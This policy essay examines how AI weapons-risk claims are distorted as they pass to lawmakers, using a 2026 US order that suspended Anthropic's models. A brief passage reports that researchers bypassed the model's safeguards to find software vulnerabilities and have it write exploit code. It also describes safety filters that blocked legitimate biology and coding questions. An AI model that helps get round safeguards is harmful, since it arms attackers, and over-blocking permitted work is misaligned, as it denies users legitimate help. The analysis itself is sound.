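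People know within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, but a weapons warning phrased as "not if but when" never becomes a false alarm, so the speaker may keep an audience's trust without having earned it. Iraq was an exception because inspectors could search the country and find nothing. In August 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the House of Commons to support military action after a chemical attack in Syria. He acknowledged that the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" the well of public opinion, and he lost by 285 votes to 272. United Nations inspectors confirmed the following month that someone had used sarin. Members had other reasons to vote against him, including a wish to wait for those inspectors, so the vote is only suggestive evidence that an inaccurate warning can make a later, accurate one fail, as one would expect.

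### Screening DNA or withdrawing a model

Proposals for reducing AI's contribution to weapons risk vary in cost as widely as the measures in the table. CSIS analysts describe better DNA screening and government testing of AI models as a "high-return, low-cost" policy. If they are right about the cost, screening is worth having even at low estimates of the risk, so its supporters have no need to exaggerate the danger.

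It is less certain that screening is "high-return". The CSIS analysts note that screening relies on lists, with 63 regulated agents for domestic orders and about 150 items for international ones, and that an AI-designed organism might match none of them. They considered such designs well beyond the best AI of 2025. If attackers could evade the lists so often that screening removed 1 percent of the expected loss instead of 10, the threshold for a $50 million programme would rise from 0.05 to 0.5 percent. Exaggerating what AI can design could therefore weaken the case for the screening now on offer while strengthening the case for a better system.

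Filters on AI models are cheap to run, but they block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Before the update, people who asked about laboratory results or symptoms often got a worse answer because of a precaution against weapons.

Withholding a model from everyone costs far more. This happened briefly in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a few trusted cybersecurity partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Lutnick let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June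 and lifted the controls on 30 June.

Nobody has published an estimate of the total harm, but some of the people affected are known. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists cyber defenders in partner countries and foreign staff at American companies among those the order shut out. The loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected foreign customers to hesitate before buying American AI that Washington could switch off. The source had sales to protect, but the worry is plausible, and the damage could outlast the 19 days.

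### Was the order about weapons?

There is no public evidence that fear of biological weapons prompted the order, though a reader who had followed the debate in Congress might assume it did. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, written before the order became public, explained that the Commerce Department can use such private orders to prevent exports that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick's letter instead cited his fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he barred all foreign nationals under a rule about certain countries' military intelligence, and did not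 explain what those users would do with the models.

The immediate trigger was a software security finding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers bypassed some of the model's safeguards and used the bypass to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". The official case therefore did include a weapons claim, but it concerned cyberattacks and was considerably stronger than Anthropic's description of the same finding.

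Both accounts come from interested parties. Sacks also said that the company had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking what the factual basis for his decision was and whether other public models had the same capability.

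That was the right question, because it concerns *r*. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 removed almost none of that particular risk, and no probability of attack, however high, would have justified the withdrawal. The government's best reply is that the bypass might have indicated wider weakness in the safeguards, which would be a reason to suspend the model while specialists checked. After two weeks of checking, Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

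## How can a claim be kept accurate on its way into law?

Four members of the House asked the Commerce Secretary for the factual basis of his order against Anthropic's models six days after he issued it. Experts, press officers, aides and legislators can all act earlier, by keeping a claim from changing as they pass it on. Researchers have tested a few ways of doing this, mostly on people who don't make policy. The other methods are supported by little more than common sense.

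### What an expert can put in the first version

In 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent, but they wrote to Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who drafted the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement.

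Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested how much such vagueness reduces accuracy. They rounded 888,328 percentage forecasts of international events, made by 1,832 people, into the broad categories that phrases like "likely" stand for. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which tries to forecast mass killings, that precision helped most with very rare events.

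Attacks with weapons of mass harm are very rare. On NATO's standard probability scale, anything below 10 percent is "highly unlikely". In Righetti's model of an epidemic started by a lone attacker, the yearly risk rises from 0.15 percent to 1 percent if AI passes certain tests. Both figures get the same NATO label, so a report that used only the label would leave out a nearly sevenfold increase.

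Readers also disagree about what words like "likely" mean. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, showed 1,202 people NATO's scale of probability words and then an invented intelligence forecast. Readers who saw "likely" or "unlikely" in the forecast gave an estimate inside the intended range about 40 percent of the time. Those who saw a numerical range did so 69 percent of the time, and adding the word to the numbers made no difference. Participants could look at the scale again before answering, but only about half did. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that readers often ignore a separate key, so the number belongs in the sentence.

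Percentages do not seem to encourage rash decisions about risky military operations, although many analysts object that a number makes a guess look scientific and encourages rashness. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this objection on 407 security officials and 1,458 other people, who judged proposals such as a hostage rescue after reading the risks in either words or percentages. In one group of 199 officials, those who read percentages were more cautious. Their average support for the raid was 4.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.3 among those who read words, and their support for waiting for more information was 4.1, compared with 3.1. In the other group of officials, support for acting barely differed. Nobody knows whether percentages would make legislators slower to approve a safeguard.

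In the same study, however, officials who had to estimate probabilities as percentages had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who chose from a list of phrases, because they were too certain. Most of the gap came from the weakest forecasters, and there was no significant difference among the better half. An expert who gives a number should therefore have some practice at doing so, and should give a range.

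Numbers may not help the expert's reputation. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that forecasters who called an event improbable kept more credibility by using a number if the event then happened, but by using words if it didn't. Since rare attacks usually don't happen, experts on them will usually keep more credibility by using vague words than by using numbers.

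Experts can also state the actor, the conditions, the time frame and what would change their minds. Righetti's estimate includes nearly all of this. He puts the yearly risk at 0.15 to 13 percent if AI passes the tests, though he gives no date by which he expects AI to pass them. No experiment shows that stating these details helps them survive retelling, but an aide can't preserve a condition that the expert never mentioned.

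### What a press officer or an aide can keep

Press officers often assume that caveats reduce coverage. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with nine British press offices and 312 press releases about health research. The researchers suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence for some releases, an explicit caveat for others, and both for the rest. The offices could refuse, and they adopted 66 of the 111 proposed statements and caveats.

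About 55 percent of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had tried to align the claims with the evidence. Headlines were only slightly more accurate with this effort, matching the evidence 56 percent of the time compared with 52 percent without it. When a release contained a statement about cause and effect, about four news stories in five still left it out. Careful wording therefore seems to improve accuracy only modestly, but without reducing coverage, at least for health stories, which are less frightening than stories about weapons.

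Exaggeration may bring little benefit. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier findings that many exaggerations in the news were already in university press releases, which scientists approve, and that exaggerated releases did not get more coverage.

Aides and reporters can link to the original source and quote its main sentence above their own summary. The best evidence for this is Jagiello and Hills's experiment, in which rereading the source documents made people's accounts much more factually accurate but left most of their slant in place. Quoting the sentence also reaches readers who don't open the link.

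### One result told two ways

Here is an invented but typical result:

> Within eight weeks, 12 of 100 beginners who used an AI model with its safeguards off completed a set of harmless laboratory tasks, compared with 6 of 100 who used only the internet. The difference could be due to chance. The organisers supplied the laboratory and all the materials.

The table shows how the result might change over three steps, and what each person could have written in the same number of words.

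| Step | Distorted version | Version that keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | Our trial found that AI doubled the success rate of people with no scientific training at laboratory tasks relevant to biological weapons. | In our trial, 12 in 100 beginners finished harmless laboratory tasks with AI and 6 without, a gap that chance could explain. |
| Headline | AI makes amateurs twice as likely to build a bioweapon, study finds | AI may help beginners in the lab, but most fail, study finds |
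| Speech | Anyone with a chatbot and a grudge can now make a weapon that kills millions. | AI might help a few more beginners do lab work, and we need better tests. |

The press officer could defend every word of the distorted release, since 12 is twice 6 and the tasks were relevant. But "doubled" leaves out the 88 people who failed, and "relevant to" makes it easy for the headline writer to mention a weapon instead of the tasks. The speechwriter then adds a motive and a death toll, neither of which the trial measured.

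Even the careful versions omit that the safeguards were off, and the speech has no numbers. The most important details to keep in a short sentence are what people did and how many of them failed, because a listener who knows both will find it hard to imagine a weapon in every home.

The headline "AI gives beginners no help, trial finds" would be just as inaccurate as the distorted one, because the result is statistically compatible with anything from 2 fewer to 14 more successes per hundred people.

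### Questions for legislators

A legislator can recover most of what a short claim has lost by asking seven questions:

1. Did the people in the test answer questions, write plans or do the work?
2. Who were they, and what did the comparison group use?
3. Out of 100 people, how many succeeded with AI and how many without it?
4. What would a real attacker still have to do?
5. How many people would try, and what is that estimate based on?
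6. By what date do you expect this, and what result would change your mind?
7. How much of the risk would this bill remove, and who would pay for it?

There is no direct evidence that such a list improves legislation, and the closest evidence comes from medicine. In an Australian trial published in 2011, Heather Shepherd and colleagues sent actors posing as patients to family doctors. The doctors gave more information when the actors asked what their options were, what the benefits and harms were, and how likely those benefits and harms were. But a doctor has less reason than a lobbyist to avoid such questions, and a witness with five minutes can talk about something else. Members of Congress can send witnesses written questions after a hearing, which gives the witnesses time to look up the answers and leaves a text that others can check.

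The fifth question is the most useful for weapons claims because witnesses can't answer it with test results. It is better for a witness to say that nobody knows the answer than to give a death toll.

### An office to do the checking

Few members of Congress have time to follow up seven answers. For two decades, the Office of Technology Assessment did this kind of work for them. Its governing board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from each chamber. Staff recruited advisers with opposing interests, sent drafts to outside reviewers and set out options without recommending one. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote in a paper for the office that the prospect of a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too remote to serve as a basis for policy. Pentagon officials wanted the paper withdrawn, so the office asked outside experts to review it. They supported Carter, and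 the office did not withdraw the paper.

Congress then spent billions of dollars on missile defence anyway. Legislators can ignore a careful claim even when their own staff produce it, and no office can prevent that. Critics also found the office slow, since a full study often took more than a year. When Congress closed it in 1995, members lost a body that could tell them what a claim was based on before they voted. But even while the office was open, its own anthrax estimate spread without the conditions attached to it, so restoring the office would not be enough to keep claims accurate.

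### When guesses look like measurements

Formal risk assessment should supply the probability that most warnings lack. In 1997, the General Accounting Office complained that nobody had properly assessed the terrorist threat. In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer model of bioterrorism that ranked 28 biological agents by risk, and it asked the National Academies to review the model. *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (National Research Council, 2008), the resulting report, advised officials not to base decisions on the model until DHS had corrected it.

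The model divided an attack into a long series of events, such as choosing a target and acquiring an agent. Dozens of experts guessed the probability of each event, and the computer multiplied the guesses and combined them with simulations of disease. Five members of the review committee wrote in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) that the simulations needed data that did not exist for any agent on the list, even anthrax, so DHS had to fill the gaps with broad assumptions. They called the outcome an "illusion regarding the precision of the results".

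Multiplication can make small errors large. If ten guesses are each 50 percent too high, their product is about 58 times the true value (1.5¹⁰). Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but experts who share the same sources and fears may well err in the same direction, and the final figure looks equally precise either way.

The National Research Council also objected that DHS reported only relative risks. A reader could learn that one agent was twice as dangerous as another, but not whether the danger was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly complained that the assessment did not show how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other threats.

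The committee's most fundamental criticism was that the model treated terrorists like earthquakes. Experts supplied fixed probabilities for what terrorists would choose, but terrorists can see a defence and choose something else. Suppose an attacker has a 60 percent chance of using a weapon that would kill 10,000 people and a 40 percent chance of using one that would kill 8,000. The expected toll of an attack is 9,200. If the probabilities are fixed, a perfect defence against the first weapon cuts that toll by 65 percent. If the attacker switches to the second weapon, the toll is 8,000, a reduction of only 13 percent. The committee wanted DHS to calculate attackers' choices from their aims and the defences they face.

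Parnell and colleagues argued that the method could also understate the danger. Before September 2001, experts would have given small probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center and to their using airliners as weapons, and multiplying those probabilities would have made the attack look negligible. This argument is weaker than their others, because any one precise plot is improbable, even when the chance of some large attack is substantial. But an official who read the list one line at a time could easily underestimate the danger in this way.

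DHS replied that some of the recommendations were "not readily actionable" and went far beyond a review of methods. The review took two years and cost $450,000, and Fox News' *terrorism risk review outdated before release* called it practically outdated by the time it came out. Parnell and colleagues answered that DHS's updated 2008 model had the same basic faults.

Independent reviewers also find risks officials have underestimated. According to Government Executive's *Panel* (2010), a later review found that DHS had overlooked ways pathogens could escape from a laboratory it planned to build in Kansas, such as during the cleaning of large animal pens.

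Righetti's model of AI risk also depends on guesses, but he published them, along with an online version in which readers can substitute their own. He notes that experts who used similar models of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions. Anyone who repeats his 1 percent should include the range, which is wide enough to show that the figure is a judgement.

### Triggers agreed in advance

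If legislators can agree on what would show that a risk had grown, they don't have to settle how large it is today. Panjabi proposed this approach for AI in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (October 2026).

Raj Panjabi's model is the response to a 2023 alert, when the H5N1 strain of bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Officials had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would signal an emergency. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years and found nothing unusual, so Panjabi advised waiting. Agreeing on the sign beforehand kept them from overreacting and would have made a real outbreak hard to dismiss.

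Three days before Panjabi's article appeared, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. Panjabi objected that it mostly left companies to decide when a risk was serious enough to act on. He proposed three triggers, each with a response:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test models before release |
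| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA company, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing for biological design tools |
| Proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA companies, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of DNA-printing machines |

These triggers are better than "AI answered a dangerous question", but they are harder to use than the one for bird flu. Officials would need some of the responses already in place to notice that a trigger had been met. Without tracing tools, for example, a DNA company may not know that AI designed a sequence. Panjabi also does not say who would decide whether a trigger has been met, and "substantially" is open to interpretation. In Active Site's 2025 trial, beginners with AI got further, but no more of them finished.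 People could argue for months about whether a result like that meets a trigger.

Congress could help by adopting a numerical threshold, such as one similar to Righetti's ten more successes per hundred people. Researchers would need about 280 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 15 percent, compared with 153 in the 2025 trial. Such trials take months, so a legal trigger that depends on them will always be based on results from older AI systems.

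The main objection to triggers is that the evidence may come too late. With an engineered virus, sustained transmission between people would mean that the attack had already succeeded. Officials can reduce this problem by tying cheap, reversible measures to weak early signs and saving expensive ones for strong evidence. They will then have more false alarms, but each will cost less. As evidence that triggers work, Panjabi offers one success, described by the person who made the decision.

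### Measures that don't depend on the estimate

Some measures are worth taking whether the risk is high or low. Under the decision rule and illustrative prices given earlier, a $50 million measure is worth its cost at every point in Righetti's range of 0.15 to 13 percent, while a $20 billion measure is not worth its cost at any point. Only the case for the $500 million measure depends on which estimate is right, so legislators could approve the $50 million measure now and debate only the $500 million one.

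Other measures have benefits even if no one attacks. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* calls for more attention to laboratory safety, on the grounds that AI will bring more people into biological work and so probably cause more accidents. Better safety would prevent some accidents and some deliberate misuse, so a legislator who dismisses the threat of bioterrorism could still vote for it. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), gives detection and response their own chapters alongside prevention, and uses Covid-19 as the test of American disease monitoring. But a measure with broad appeal can still be poor value. Officials in the 1990s used the same "dual purpose" argument for purchases that had little everyday use, so each measure still needs a price and an estimate of what it would achieve.

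### When a demand for proof is a way to delay

All of these practices give opponents of regulation more to demand before any rule is made. In 1925, after lead poisoning had killed workers at a New Jersey plant, the US Surgeon General called a conference on leaded gasoline. His advisers found no good grounds for a ban but wanted more research. The industry paid for nearly all the research over the next forty years, and its medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, insisted that critics first prove harm. The government began to remove lead from gasoline only in the 1970s.

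Kehoe's demand looks much like the one government auditors made about terrorism in 1997, but the auditors wanted an assessment that officials could have carried out, while no finding seemed to be enough for Kehoe. Legislators can tell the two kinds of demand apart by asking the person who wants proof what result would be sufficient, who should pay for the study and when it should be finished.

For weapons, some proof will never be available in time. No trial can show how many people want to commit mass murder, and a legislator who waits for certainty about that could get it only after an attack. Congress could instead write a deadline for the study into the law. If the study isn't finished by then, the safeguard takes effect, which gives those who asked for proof a reason to help produce it.
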